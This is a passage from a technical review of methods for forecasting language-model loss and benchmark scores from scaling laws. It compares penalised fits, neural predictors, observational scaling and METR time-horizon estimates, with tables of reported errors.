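| Method | Image classifiers, 72 curves | Language models, 192 curves | Double descent, 16 curves | Small GPT models, 24 curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 0.105 | 0.073 | 0.114 | 0.053 |
| Power law with a floor | 0.082 | 0.055 | 0.114 | 0.055 |
| Power law with a floor and a slow start | 0.042 | 0.041 | 0.091 | 0.036 |
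| Broken power law | 0.041 | 0.100 | 0.047 | 0.030 |
| LC-PFN | 0.043 | 0.029 | 0.071 | 0.031 |
| New network | 0.028 | 0.027 | 0.034 | 0.026 |

(LC-PFN is an earlier prior-data fitted network for learning curves in general. In double descent, error falls, rises and falls again.)

The new network had the lowest error on all four sets, but only the last column consists entirely of curves over model size. The curves in the first two columns show how one model improves with more data. The 24 small GPT curves, with seven points each, are the closest to a developer's ladder, and on them the network's error was only slightly lower than the broken power law's. These curves come from only 12 training configurations, each of which contributes one curve for its final loss and one for its best loss.

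The broken power law's errors depended on how the researchers chose the number of breaks. Choosing it by the error on the last observed point, instead of the last tenth of the points, cut the double-descent error from 0.047 to 0.038. Across all the smaller language sets, this version had a slightly lower average error than the network, 0.0186 against 0.0194, although its average leaves out some fits that failed.

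Simple formulas also beat the network on some simple curves. On five language-modelling curves, the power law with a floor had an error of 0.0010, compared with 0.0013 for the network. The researchers suspect that the odd shapes in the simulations made the network less accurate on simple curves, and a further test supports this. Removing the simulated curves that rise in the middle lowered the error on the language sets from 0.019 to 0.015 but raised it on double descent from 0.033 to 0.051. The choice of simulated curves matters in the same way as the choice of penalty. The researchers adjusted the simulations by eye to resemble real curves from several fields, which may have made the test somewhat easier.

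The network's error bars were better calibrated than its rivals' on three of the four groups of curves. On the fourth, image classifiers, a Bayesian fit of the slow-start formula scored better. The network was still not well calibrated. Its average squared gap between the stated probability and the actual frequency was between 0.05 and 0.11, which corresponds to typical gaps of 23 to 34 percentage points. If the study calculated the gaps separately for each curve, some of the error is unavoidable, because a forecast that is too high at one point on a curve is usually too high at the next.

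### Learning from real training runs

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, train their network on real runs instead of simulated ones. They used models of six sizes, from 90 million to 1 billion parameters, each trained separately on 24 text collections. Testing each run on 66 benchmark tasks gave 9,504 curves of accuracy over training.

The network receives the accuracies measured so far and the amount of compute between measurements. It also receives the probability that the partly trained model gives to each of 256,000 words in a test text, because these probabilities contain more information than the average loss. It predicts five quantiles of the accuracy at a later point in training. The team randomly deleted measurements while training the network so that it would learn to handle gaps.

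In Hu and colleagues' tests, the network was given the first 20% of a run and predicted the rest. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for a logistic curve that converts loss into accuracy, even though the curve was given the true future loss. The network's 80% intervals were close to calibrated, containing 77.6% of the outcomes. The network also correctly predicted which of two runs would finish with the higher accuracy 76.6% of the time, against 63.7% for the logistic curve.

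The comparison was uneven because the logistic curve lacked important information. The team fitted it to the earlier runs and never adjusted it to the accuracies observed in the new run. A version of the network that saw only those accuracies, without any loss data, still achieved about 90% of the improvement. Much of the network's advantage could therefore come from knowing how the new run had started rather than from its flexibility. Fairer baselines would have been a logistic curve shifted to pass through the latest observed accuracy and a forecast that accuracy stays where it is.

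Training on real language models probably helped, in addition to having the start of the run. LC-PFN, which was trained on general simulated learning curves, was also given the first 20% of the run but did only about as well as the logistic curve.

The network also had the lowest error of all the methods on unfamiliar models. Hu and colleagues tested it on Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters and on OLMo-Hybrid-7B, which combines the usual attention layers with recurrent ones. The logistic curve's errors on these models were about four times its errors on new random seeds of familiar models. The network had lower error than the logistic curve even on 13 tasks that the team had used to fit the logistic curve but left out of the network's training.

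The method does not replace a ladder of small pilot runs, because the developer must complete a fifth of the large run before the network can make a forecast. It is more useful for deciding whether to continue a run than whether to start one.

In *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz*, Zhang, Wen and Ma (2026) aim to predict a run's final loss before training starts. They adapted a language model with 1.7 billion parameters to predict the loss from the run's full list of settings, and trained it on 3,225 runs from two public collections, all on models below 430 million parameters. On larger models, using up to ten times the compute of any run in the training set, its average error was more than 40% below that of the five-parameter law on one collection and more than 20% below on the other.

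The test runs included many with poor learning rates or batch sizes. The five-parameter law gives the same prediction for all runs with the same N and D, so it couldn't have predicted the differences these settings caused. Its larger error is therefore weak evidence about how well it extrapolates. The network chose good learning rates and batch sizes about as well as simple power laws designed for that purpose.

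The design still contains the useful idea, also found in *Meta Models*, of having the network predict only the difference between a run's loss and a five-parameter law, which is fitted here to the best runs. If the network has learned nothing about a setting, it can output zero, which leaves the law's prediction unchanged. Zhang and colleagues found that this improved extrapolation compared with predicting the loss directly. They don't expect the network to work for a completely new architecture or dataset without further training on runs of that kind.

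### Borrowing constants from another family

An analyst can also borrow from earlier models without using a neural network. Choshen and colleagues took the two constants that describe the effect of model size, A and a, from a published study, then estimated the other three constants of the five-parameter law from the checkpoints of a single model in the new family.

Borrowing is unavoidable in this case. With one model size, N₁, the term A/N₁ᵃ is itself a constant, so the checkpoints can't distinguish it from the loss floor. The forecast for a larger model of size N₂ is

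$$L(N_2, D) = L(N_1, D) - A\left(\frac{1}{N_1^{a}} - \frac{1}{N_2^{a}}\right).$$

The first term comes from the new model and the correction comes entirely from the earlier study.

For OLMo, a family of open language models, checkpoints at 1 billion parameters predicted the 7-billion-parameter model with an error below 1%. If both models train on 2 trillion tokens, Hoffmann and colleagues' constants give a correction of 0.17 nats between the two sizes. Leaving it out would make the forecast 8.5% too high, and getting it wrong by a fifth would cause an error of 1.7%. So the borrowed constants must have been fairly close to the truth, unless other errors happened to cancel.

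The results were much worse for OPT, whose largest model has 175 billion parameters. Forecasts for that model from models with 8.7, 13 and 30 billion parameters were off by 37%, 25% and 15%. Most of the error probably came from the constants that the team estimated from the single run, rather than from the borrowed ones. With Hoffmann and colleagues' values, the whole correction from 8.7 to 175 billion parameters is only about 0.11 nats, or roughly 5% of a loss of 2 nats.

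Early checkpoints may be one source of error, because loss often spikes at the start of training. When Choshen and colleagues fitted laws to several OPT or Pythia models at once, the errors exceeded 15% with all the checkpoints but fell to between 4% and 10% when they dropped those from the first 10 billion tokens. Using only the end of each run gave clearly worse fits than using all the checkpoints after that cutoff, even though a model halfway through training hasn't had the final reduction in learning rate that a finished model gets.

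The team also looked for pilot models that worsened the forecast, by leaving out each model size in turn and predicting it from the others. In 58% of cases, removing the model that was hard to predict worsened the final forecast more than removing any other, though the team had expected such a model to be a bad one to include. Similarly, the largest run in the five-run example is hard to predict from the rest and has the greatest weight in the forecast. An analyst who discards runs because of their leave-one-out errors could easily lose the most useful one.

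Choshen and colleagues found that three combinations of constants explain nearly all the variation between families, which suggests a less rigid way to borrow from other families. Across families, log A rises roughly in a straight line with a. If the slope of that line is k, the size term A/Nᵃ has the same value in every family when ln N = k. The families' curves for this term then all pass through one point, so the analyst could borrow that point and estimate only a, which sets the steepness. However, some of this pattern probably comes from the fitting itself. The encoder-decoder family T5-Pile didn't follow it, and four families trained on repeated data had a different relationship between B and its exponent.

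### How much to borrow

Fixing A and a at published values is equivalent to an infinitely strong penalty on deviations from those values, while fitting every constant from scratch is equivalent to no penalty. The best penalty strength usually lies in between, and earlier model families can help determine it.

Suppose the slopes of earlier model families have mean b̄ and variance τ², and the noise in one run is s. If the new family resembles the earlier ones, the best estimate of its slope comes from ridge regression that shrinks towards b̄ with penalty s²/τ². For the five-run ladder with noise of 0.01, a spread of τ = 0.01 between families gives a penalty of 1. That penalty is right for shrinking the slope towards the average of similar families, although it nearly tripled the forecast error when it shrank the slope towards zero.

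The table shows the typical error in the slope with this rule. The last column is for an unusual family whose slope differs from the average by 0.04.

| Pilot runs | Weight on earlier families | Error without borrowing | Error with borrowing, typical family | Error with borrowing, unusual family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 9% | 0.0032 | 0.0030 | 0.0046 |
| Two, a factor of ten apart | 67% | 0.014 | 0.008 | 0.027 |
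| One | 100% | Can't estimate | 0.010 | 0.040 |

With five precise runs, borrowing from other model families hardly matters. With two, borrowing cuts the error by about 40% for a typical family but nearly doubles it for the unusual one. With so few runs, the analyst also has little chance of noticing that the new family is unusual.

A hierarchical model can use the learning curves themselves to estimate how much information to borrow between them. *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws* (Schram, Hiller and colleagues, 2025) uses a Gaussian process that models each curve as a shared average curve plus its own deviation. Its largest dataset has only 30 curves, from small GPT models with five widths and six depths. The method predicts curves for untrained model sizes, then fits a straight line on logarithmic axes to the lowest losses. It assumes that curves from different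 groups, such as models of different widths, are correlated. If the correlation is weak, Schram and colleagues expect a model that sorts the curves into clusters to work better.

The experiments mostly fit this account of borrowing as a penalty. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the logistic curve relied entirely on earlier runs and did badly on new families, while the network also used the start of the new run and did well. In Choshen and colleagues' collection, borrowed constants failed for T5-Pile, whose architecture differs from that of the ordinary language models that make up most of the set.

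Leaving out single runs can't show whether borrowing is safe, because other runs from the same family stay in the fit and share its peculiarities. A proper test requires leaving out a whole family, predicting it from the rest, and repeating this for each family. With only a few families, the estimate of τ will be rough, and it gives no information about a recipe unlike any of them.

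## Predicting benchmark scores instead of loss

The fits so far have mostly predicted loss, which falls smoothly with scale. Benchmark scores are harder to fit with a straight line. A model that guesses on a four-choice test scores about 25%, and small models can stay near that level over a wide range of compute. Scores then climb, sometimes steeply, and flatten near the maximum. A line fitted to the flat start predicts almost no progress, and a line fitted to the climb eventually predicts scores above 100%.

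Scores can also jump because most benchmarks give no credit for a near miss. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the model gets each token right independently with the same probability. Raising that probability from 80% to 95% raises the share of fully correct answers from 11% to 60%. On a multiple-choice question, a model can give the right option steadily more probability but score nothing until that option becomes the most probable one.

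Benchmark scores are also noisy. On a test with 1,000 questions, a score near 30% has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points from the choice of questions alone. Retraining the model with a different random seed adds more noise. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained billion-parameter models from three seeds each and found standard deviations of up to 2 points on most tasks for some training datasets.

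### From compute to loss to score

The usual solution is to predict the score in two steps. Magnusson and colleagues use a version from Bhagia and colleagues:

$$L(C) = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}} + E, \qquad \text{score}(L) = \frac{a}{1 + e^{-k(L - L_0)}} + b.$$

The first formula predicts the model's loss on the task from compute. The second is an S-shaped curve that converts this loss into a score. With k negative, the score rises from b, usually near chance, to a + b as the loss falls, reaching the halfway point when the loss is L₀. Fitting the first formula uses only the final loss of each run, averaged over the last 10% of checkpoints to reduce noise. Fitting the second requires only matching pairs of loss and score, so it can use every checkpoint and therefore far more data.

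A hypothetical example shows how errors grow between the steps. Suppose the true curve for a four-choice test runs from 25% to 100%, with its midpoint at a loss of 1.0 and k = −6. The table shows what happens if the first step forecasts a loss 5% too high, about the average error in Bhagia and colleagues' forecasts of task loss for their 7-billion-parameter model.

| True loss | True score | Forecast score | Error in points |
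|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 31.2% | 29.2% | 2.0 |
| 1.0 | 62.5% | 56.9% | 5.6 |
| 0.5 | 96.4% | 95.9% | 0.5 |

The 5% error in loss removes 15% of the model's gain over chance in the steep part of the curve, but it has little effect near the top.

The second step can fail even if the loss forecast is perfect. Suppose the best pilot run has a loss of 1.4, so every pilot score is about 31% or lower. A curve with a maximum of 70% and a midpoint at a loss of 1.085 stays within 0.4 points of the true curve across the pilot range, much less than the noise in a 1,000-question test. But at a loss of 1.0, it gives 53.1% instead of the true 62.5%. If the loss forecast is also 5% too high, the predicted score drops to 49.9%.

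The two curves agree at first because, when scores are close to chance, raising the maximum has almost the same effect as moving the midpoint to a higher loss. This is another case of collinearity, and leave-one-out error on the pilot runs would be almost the same for both curves.

One remedy is to add an invented data point with a loss of zero and a score of 100%. This works much like a penalty, because ridge regression is equivalent to adding one made-up observation per coefficient, with an outcome of zero, to an ordinary linear regression. The invented point similarly pulls the fit towards its chosen score. In the example, it would favour the correct curve, but it would mislead if mislabelled questions kept even a perfect model well below 100%.

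### One step or two

Magnusson and colleagues tested eight variants of the method on their own models. They trained on 25 datasets, which they call recipes, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. They fitted each variant to all the smaller models and predicted the scores of the largest on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. Six of the variants gave these average errors, as a percentage of the true score:

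| Variant | Error |
|---|---|
| Two steps, loss from compute, no loss floor | 6.5% |
| Two steps, loss from compute, with a floor | 6.5% |
| The same, with the invented point and without early checkpoints | 5.6% |
| One step, score from compute | 42.9% |
| One step, score from N and D | 42.8% |
| Two steps, loss from N and D | 230.8% |

Leaving out the loss floor made no difference, but using the five-parameter law for the loss made the forecasts useless, with an average error of 65 percentage points. An error that large is hard to reach unless some forecasts fall outside the range from 0 to 100%, which the S-curve allows because a and b are free. Every model had about 100 tokens per parameter, so parameter and token counts were collinear. That alone shouldn't ruin a forecast at roughly the same ratio, so some of the fits probably failed outright.

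Even the good results are less impressive than they look, because the billion-parameter model used only 2.3 times the compute of the largest pilot run.

The one-step formula predicts the score from compute by putting the power law inside the S-curve, which gives it seven constants. Four of them, k, A, E and L₀, affect the forecast only through kA and k(E − L₀), so the data can determine at most five quantities. This redundancy can make the numerical search harder, but it doesn't limit the shapes the formula can take. A one-step fit also can't use the many pairs of loss and score that help determine the S-curve in the two-step method.

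*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) found the opposite ranking. It fitted pilot runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs and predicted the scores of larger runs. Two direct fits from compute to score, a simple scaling law and a broken power law, consistently forecast better than the two-step fits, although the two-step fits often matched the pilot runs more closely. The study attributes the worse two-step forecasts to errors in the loss that grow in the second step.

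The difference in scale may explain the disagreement. The largest pilot runs in that study used about nine times the compute of Magnusson and colleagues' largest model, so more of the pilot scores were probably well above chance, where there is a trend to fit directly. When most pilot scores are near chance, the loss may be the only useful signal.

With a direct fit, the analyst must still choose how many constants to use. In *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation*, Barseghyan, Vanyan and colleagues (2026) compared four laws for the average score of image models on classification and related tasks. They trained the models on random subsets of seven image collections, fitted the laws to runs that processed up to 50 million images, counting repeats, and predicted the scores of runs of up to 400 million. The simplest law has three constants and uses only the total number of images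 processed. The law they proposed has six and adds a term for how many different images the model saw and how often each was repeated. The errors below are in percentage points.

| Image collection | Fitted runs, 3 constants | Fitted runs, 6 constants | Larger runs, 3 constants | Larger runs, 6 constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxar (satellite) | 0.50 | 0.32 | 1.16 | 0.93 |
| SATLAS (satellite) | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
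| Ego4D (first-person video) | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Waymo (driving) | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| nuPlan (driving) | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 2.00 |
| YFCC15M (web photographs) | 0.33 | 0.19 | 1.29 | 2.24 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 2.34 | 0.80 | 5.07 | 9.48 |

The six-constant law fitted the pilot runs at least as well as the three-constant law on every collection, but it forecast better on only three, by at most 0.23 points. On three of the others, it did worse by about 1 to 4.4 points. On the satellite images, smaller subsets produced better models at the same budget, which the three-constant law can't represent. On ImageNet, the pattern in the small runs partly reversed in larger ones. A subset of about half the images scored 0.93 points higher than the full set after 20 million presentations and 4.65 points lower after 100 million. No fit with a penalty chosen from the early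 runs could reliably predict such a reversal.

### How many tasks scale reliably

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined existing results on 46 language tasks and found predictable scaling on 18 (39%). It counts a task as predictable if its score closely follows a straight line after a simple transformation of the pretraining loss, such as taking its exponential. On the other 28, scores fell as models got larger, rose and fell, showed no trend, were too noisy, or improved suddenly.

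The definition is based on how closely a curve fits, so 39% isn't the share of tasks on which someone forecast a large model's score correctly. It excludes tasks with a sudden S-shaped improvement because those curves are hard to extrapolate, even though the two-step method is designed for that shape. It also takes the loss as given, so it doesn't include any error in predicting the loss.

The relationship between loss and benchmark score depended on the text used to measure the loss. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, models trained on two web datasets, C4 and RedPajama, followed the same curve when the team measured loss on C4. When it measured loss on computer code instead, the C4 models appeared much better at the same loss. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, the same change reversed which dataset looked better. A two-step forecast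 fitted to one dataset may therefore fail on another, even if each curve fits its own runs well.

Lourie and colleagues also compared ten tasks that appeared in both the original results and *DataDecide*, and showed three whose trends differed. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in the original results but improved steadily in *DataDecide*, where the test had a different number of answer choices. BoolQ showed no trend in *DataDecide*, but only because the models there covered too narrow a range of losses. Some of the 28 irregular tasks might also look regular over a wider range.

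The team says its conclusion applies to current practice and that better methods might overcome the problems. In the later *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues repeat the 39% figure and argue that benchmark forecasts have the same tuning problems as loss forecasts, plus others. To avoid these, they rely on earlier evidence that models with the same pretraining loss have the same capabilities, provided the training data stays fixed. A developer comparing only architectures on one dataset can then compare losses and skip the second step. This doesn't help a developer who is choosing between datasets or needs the score itself.

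### Ranking datasets at one small size

When the aim is to choose a dataset, the forecast only has to put the candidates in the right order. Magnusson and colleagues measured how often each method picked the better of two datasets, judged by the average scores of billion-parameter models over three seeds. Ranking the datasets by the scores of 150-million-parameter models alone, which takes about 2% of the compute of the larger models, was right for about 80% of pairs. With 25 datasets there are 300 pairs, so about 60 were in the wrong order.

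None of the eight scaling-law variants did better than single-size rankings that used the same compute. The variants with two or three constants in the loss step were among the best, but only matched the rankings.

Ranking datasets at one size assumes that their curves never cross, much as a fit with an infinitely strong penalty on differences between their slopes would. Fitting a separate slope for each dataset allows for crossings but adds noise. In the five-run example, with two datasets and noise of standard deviation s in every run, the difference between each dataset's largest pilot run has a standard deviation of 1.41s, compared with 1.90s for the difference between two separately extrapolated lines at the target. Separate lines predict the gap at the target more accurately only if the slopes differ by more than about 0.63s per decade of compute.

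Magnusson and colleagues report that the observed trends often cross, though noise makes real crossings hard to identify. A partial penalty, which shrinks each dataset's slope towards the average for all 25, would be an obvious compromise, but it wasn't among the eight variants.

Changing the metric used for the small models helped more than changing the curve. On two programming benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, the small models' accuracy was almost useless for ranking datasets, but the average probability they gave to the correct answer ranked about 80% of dataset pairs correctly. Using this probability didn't help on two mathematics benchmarks, and when the small models used nearly as much compute as the large ones, accuracy usually ranked datasets better.

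### Predicting one benchmark from others

A forecaster without a series of pilot runs can use public models instead. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used about 100 public models, and their main analysis covered 77 base models from 21 families, with scores on eight standard benchmarks. Different families get different results from the same compute, so the team replaced compute with measures of general capability derived from the benchmark scores.

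1. They applied principal component analysis to the table of scores. The first component is the weighted combination of benchmarks that varies most between models. Each later component captures as much of the remaining variation as possible while being uncorrelated with the earlier ones.
2. They kept three components, which held about 97% of the variation. The first alone held nearly 80%.
3. They fitted a new task's score as a linear function of the three components, passed through an S-curve to keep it between 0 and 1.

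The fit has no explicit penalty, but dropping the minor components has a similar effect. Benchmark scores are highly collinear, since a model that is good at one is usually good at the rest. The variance of a coefficient estimated along a component is inversely proportional to that component's share of the variation. Suppose the first three of eight components hold 80%, 12% and 5% of the variation, and the other five hold 0.6% each. The coefficient along any of those five has about 133 times the variance of the coefficient along the first. In an ordinary linear regression, ridge multiplies each estimate by d/(d + λ), where d is the component's share and λ is the penalty in the same units, so it shrinks the estimates along minor components the most.

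| Component | Share of variation | Ridge with λ = 2% | Keeping three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 0.98 | 1 |
| Second | 12% | 0.86 | 1 |
| Third | 5% | 0.71 | 1 |
| Each of the other five | 0.6% | 0.23 | 0 |

Both methods nearly preserve the well-determined directions and suppress the uncertain ones, but when components are dropped, each one is either kept whole or removed. Dropping components also ignores the task being predicted, so it can discard a minor component that matters for that task. In Ruan and colleagues' fit for three-digit subtraction, the coefficient on the third component was more than six times that on the first. When the fit was converted back to benchmark scores, the largest weight was on a multilingual test of working out what pronouns refer to. Working out pronouns is an unlikely cause of skill at subtraction, which shows how little individual coefficients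 mean when the predictors are collinear.

### Tests on stronger and newer models

Ruan and colleagues used forward hold-outs, normally fitting to the 47 models with no more training compute than Llama-2-7B (8.4 × 10²² FLOPs) and predicting the other 30. They calculated the components only from the models used in the fit, so no information leaked from the test set. For arithmetic tasks, they cut the compute limit to a quarter of its usual value because many models below the usual limit already had nearly perfect scores.

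On four tasks that earlier researchers had described as emergent, meaning that the ability seemed to appear suddenly, the three components predicted scores with a much lower mean squared error than training compute did. The published formula for unscrambling words is a smooth curve that can look like a jump, rising from a score of about 9% at the compute of Llama-2-7B to 44% at ten times that compute within the same family.

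The team also varied the share of held-out models from 60% to 5%. In seven of eight comparisons on emergent tasks, predictions from three components had a lower overall error than predictions from compute or model size. Those errors are slightly optimistic, because three was also the number of components that worked best in most of the team's experiments.

A later test avoids this problem. The team published its formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama-3.1-405B. The forecasts for the emergent tasks matched the results well. Forecasts for grade-school mathematics problems without step-by-step reasoning were somewhat off, but still better than those based on compute.

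The method needs the new model's scores on standard benchmarks, so these results don't show that it can predict a model's performance before training. Its forecast of GPT-4's performance as an agent, for example, used GPT-4's own results on simpler tests. For a planned model, the analyst would first have to predict the components from compute, using a line fitted to earlier models in the family, and any error in that step would carry into the predicted score.

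Comparing the components with raw compute across many families also puts compute at a disadvantage, because the families differ in efficiency. Ruan and colleagues found that accurate forecasts from compute within a single family typically needed at least five models. Even then, for both families they tested, Qwen1.5 and OPT, the forecast was accurate on one task and failed on another.

### Ridge with 1 to 128 models

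Kang and Lee (2026), in *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks*, tested how well ridge regression predicts a model's score on one image-understanding benchmark from its scores on 13 or 14 others. They varied the number of models in the fit from 1 to 128. The table gives the average error in percentage points over 30 random splits.

| Benchmark | 1 model | 4 models | 8 models | 16 models | 64 models |
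|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMT-Bench | 11.4 | 7.4 | 6.1 | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| BLINK | 11.9 | 7.9 | 6.5 | 5.8 | 4.9 |
| ScienceQA | 16.8 | 11.7 | 10.3 | 8.6 | 6.5 |
| TextVQA | 21.1 | 16.9 | 13.9 | 12.3 | 10.2 |

Going from 64 to 128 models reduced the error by at most 0.3 points on the three benchmarks with enough data.

With one model, ridge with an unpenalised intercept can only predict that model's score for every other model, so the first column shows how much two randomly chosen models differ. This gives a rough baseline for the other columns. If scores are normally distributed, predicting the average of four models would have 79% of the one-model error, or 9.0 points on MMT-Bench and 16.7 on TextVQA. With four models, ridge did somewhat better than that on MMT-Bench and no better on TextVQA. With 64 models, it had about half the error of predicting the average on MMT-Bench and about two-thirds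 on TextVQA.

With four or eight models and at least 13 predictors, ordinary least squares has no unique solution, but ridge always does. Ok and colleagues report no comparison with an unpenalised or flexible fit on this task, so we can't tell how much the penalty helped. They also used random rather than forward splits, so the error could be much larger for a model stronger than all those in the fit.

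## Frontier training: where the small-sample assumptions fail

The data available for forecasting frontier models, the most capable of their time, depend on who is making the forecast. A laboratory can train its own ladder of models, using one recipe at several sizes, and knows what went into each run. An outsider usually has only released models, which were trained with different recipes and often with undisclosed amounts of compute.

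GPT-4 is the best-known case of a laboratory successfully predicting a large model's performance from its own smaller models. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI forecast the model's final loss on the company's own code from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI fitted a power law in compute with a floor, which has only three constants. It made the forecast shortly after the run began, without using the run's early results, and the forecast was very accurate. OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's success on programming problems from models with at most a thousandth of its compute, which worked well except on the easiest group of problems, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. These results support simple formulas, but they come from one large model, and OpenAI didn't publish a comparison with a more flexible fit.

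OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's pretraining losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), and Anthropic's chief science officer responded with his company's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). These newest disclosures are less useful for judging forecasts, because a curve of loss over time doesn't show how accurately either company's pilot runs had predicted those losses. The clearest recent test is the open Marin project's forecast, which came within 0.2% at 333 times the compute. Some ladders are also large samples. *Predictable Scale* (2025), which introduced the nine-constant Farseer law, trained about 1,000 models.

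*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) fits scores from two public leaderboards, data that outsiders can use. It predicts the scores of ten withheld models with 1.7 to 72 billion parameters, and nearly all its 95% intervals contain the observed scores. This is encouraging, but the fit included smaller models from each withheld model's family, which isn't possible for a new company's first model.

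### What the fits assume

A penalised fit assumes that the same coefficients describe the pilot runs and the target. A leave-one-out check also assumes that the runs' errors are independent and that predicting the target is like predicting a held-out pilot run. In frontier training, these assumptions amount to five conditions.

| Assumption | Laboratory's own ladder | Outsider's set of releases |
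|---|---|---|
| The runs share a recipe | True of pretraining, by design | False |
| Their errors are independent | True if each run is separate | False if releases share a pretrained model |
| The relationship continues beyond the data | Unknown | Unknown, and recent trends have changed |
| The fit includes all the important inputs | Often true for loss, less often for capability | Usually false |
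| The target keeps its meaning | True for loss on a fixed text | Doubtful for many benchmarks |

Even a laboratory can struggle to meet the first condition, because the best recipe may depend on scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with made-up numbers. In the example, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token, is 1.1 times as efficient as a standard model at 10²⁰ FLOPs but 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵.

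With the slope from the five-run example, the new design would lower the excess loss by only 1% at the smaller scale and 13% at the larger. If the noise in each run is 2.3%, a developer who trains one pilot run of each design could easily miss the 1% difference and reject the better design. A full ladder of the new design would have a slope about 11% steeper, and a fit to it could predict the gain if the efficiency rises steadily. But a penalty that pulls the slope towards the old design's would make the forecast understate that gain. If the benefit appears only above the pilot range, no fit to the ladder can predict it.

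Davidson expects this effect to be small when a company compares one year's algorithms with the next year's, because training compute grows only a few-fold in a year. It could be much larger for a ladder whose target run uses hundreds or thousands of times the compute of its largest run.

The second condition can fail when a chart includes several versions of one model. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR (2026), studied how fast Anthropic's models were improving. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) notes that two of the unreleased models on METR's chart share dates with public ones, and infers that each pair are checkpoints of the same pretrained model. The scores within each pair differ by less than two points. Leaving out one member of such a pair is a weak test, as is leaving out one checkpoint of a single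 pilot run. The latent-variable study avoids this problem by removing, before it predicts a model, every model of the same size derived from that model.

Missing inputs cause a different kind of error. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later training stage that rewards successful answers. A fit that uses only pretraining loss must predict roughly the same score for both models, whatever the penalty. If reinforcement learning had grown in step with pretraining in earlier models, the estimated effect of lower loss could have included the effect of reinforcement learning, and the fit could have worked well until the two stopped growing together.

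Test-time compute, which a model uses while answering, is another missing input. According to *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026), the crucial limit is how much compute per task the model used in training. If training allowed at most 100,000 tokens of reasoning per task, an early reasoning model might gain nothing from going beyond that, while a newer one might keep improving up to a million tokens or more.

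Tillman measures the extrapolation slope by extending the curve fitted below the limit. If the extended curve predicts a rise from 60% to 80% and the model reaches 70%, the slope is 0.5. Results below the limit contain no direct information about this slope. A laboratory can measure it on finished models, but outsiders mostly can't, because they don't know how much training compute went to each task.

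### A mistaken penalty in the time-horizon data

The last condition, that the target keeps its meaning, matters most for forecasts of METR's time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR tests each model on about 230 tasks and fits

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a human t hours, h is the time horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

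Until March 2026, METR's fit also had a ridge penalty on β, which made every curve too flat. METR (2026) calls the penalty a mistake in a note on its modelling assumptions. For the strongest models, most tasks are shorter than the horizon. A flatter curve that still matches the high success rates on those tasks falls to 50% at a greater task length, so the penalty inflated the best models' estimated horizons. Removing it lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

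METR then tried shrinking each model's slope towards the average slope instead of zero. It checked the fits by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicting each model's results on that family. Predictions kept improving as the penalty grew, so the best fit gave every model the same slope. This is direct evidence that a penalty with a sensible target can help, although METR was predicting how existing models would do on new tasks, not how larger models would perform.

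In the same check, the mistaken fit, the corrected fit and a much more flexible local regression all had similar errors on the held-out tasks. However, the choice of fit had a large effect on the horizon. For Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, the corrected fit gave 12 hours, while the version with a shared slope gave about 8.

The 12-hour estimate was also sensitive to a few individual results and to the choice of tasks. When METR changed the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the estimated horizon fell to 9 hours. Strictly better results lowered the estimate because the few failures on easy tasks had been flattening the curve. Using only the tasks that METR keeps private lowered the horizon to just over 7 hours. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

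Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, relaxes a different assumption. METR's curve treats each tenfold increase in human time as the same increase in difficulty for AI. Fithian replaces this linear relationship with a spline, fitted to 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and finds that the curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The more flexible fit also did better in cross-validation. Together with METR's result, this suggests restricting each model's slope, which the data determine poorly, while letting a curve shared by all models bend.

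### Trends over time and trends over compute

Most public forecasts of frontier AI use a date as the input. METR's trend in time horizons is the best-known example. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January, its long-run estimate of the doubling time remained 196 days. The forecasts for GPT-4 used compute instead. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) predicts benchmark scores from either input, directly or by first predicting a general measure of capability.

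The two kinds of forecast hold different things constant. If algorithmic progress acts like extra compute, the yearly change in log excess loss is

$$-a\,(g_C + g_A),$$

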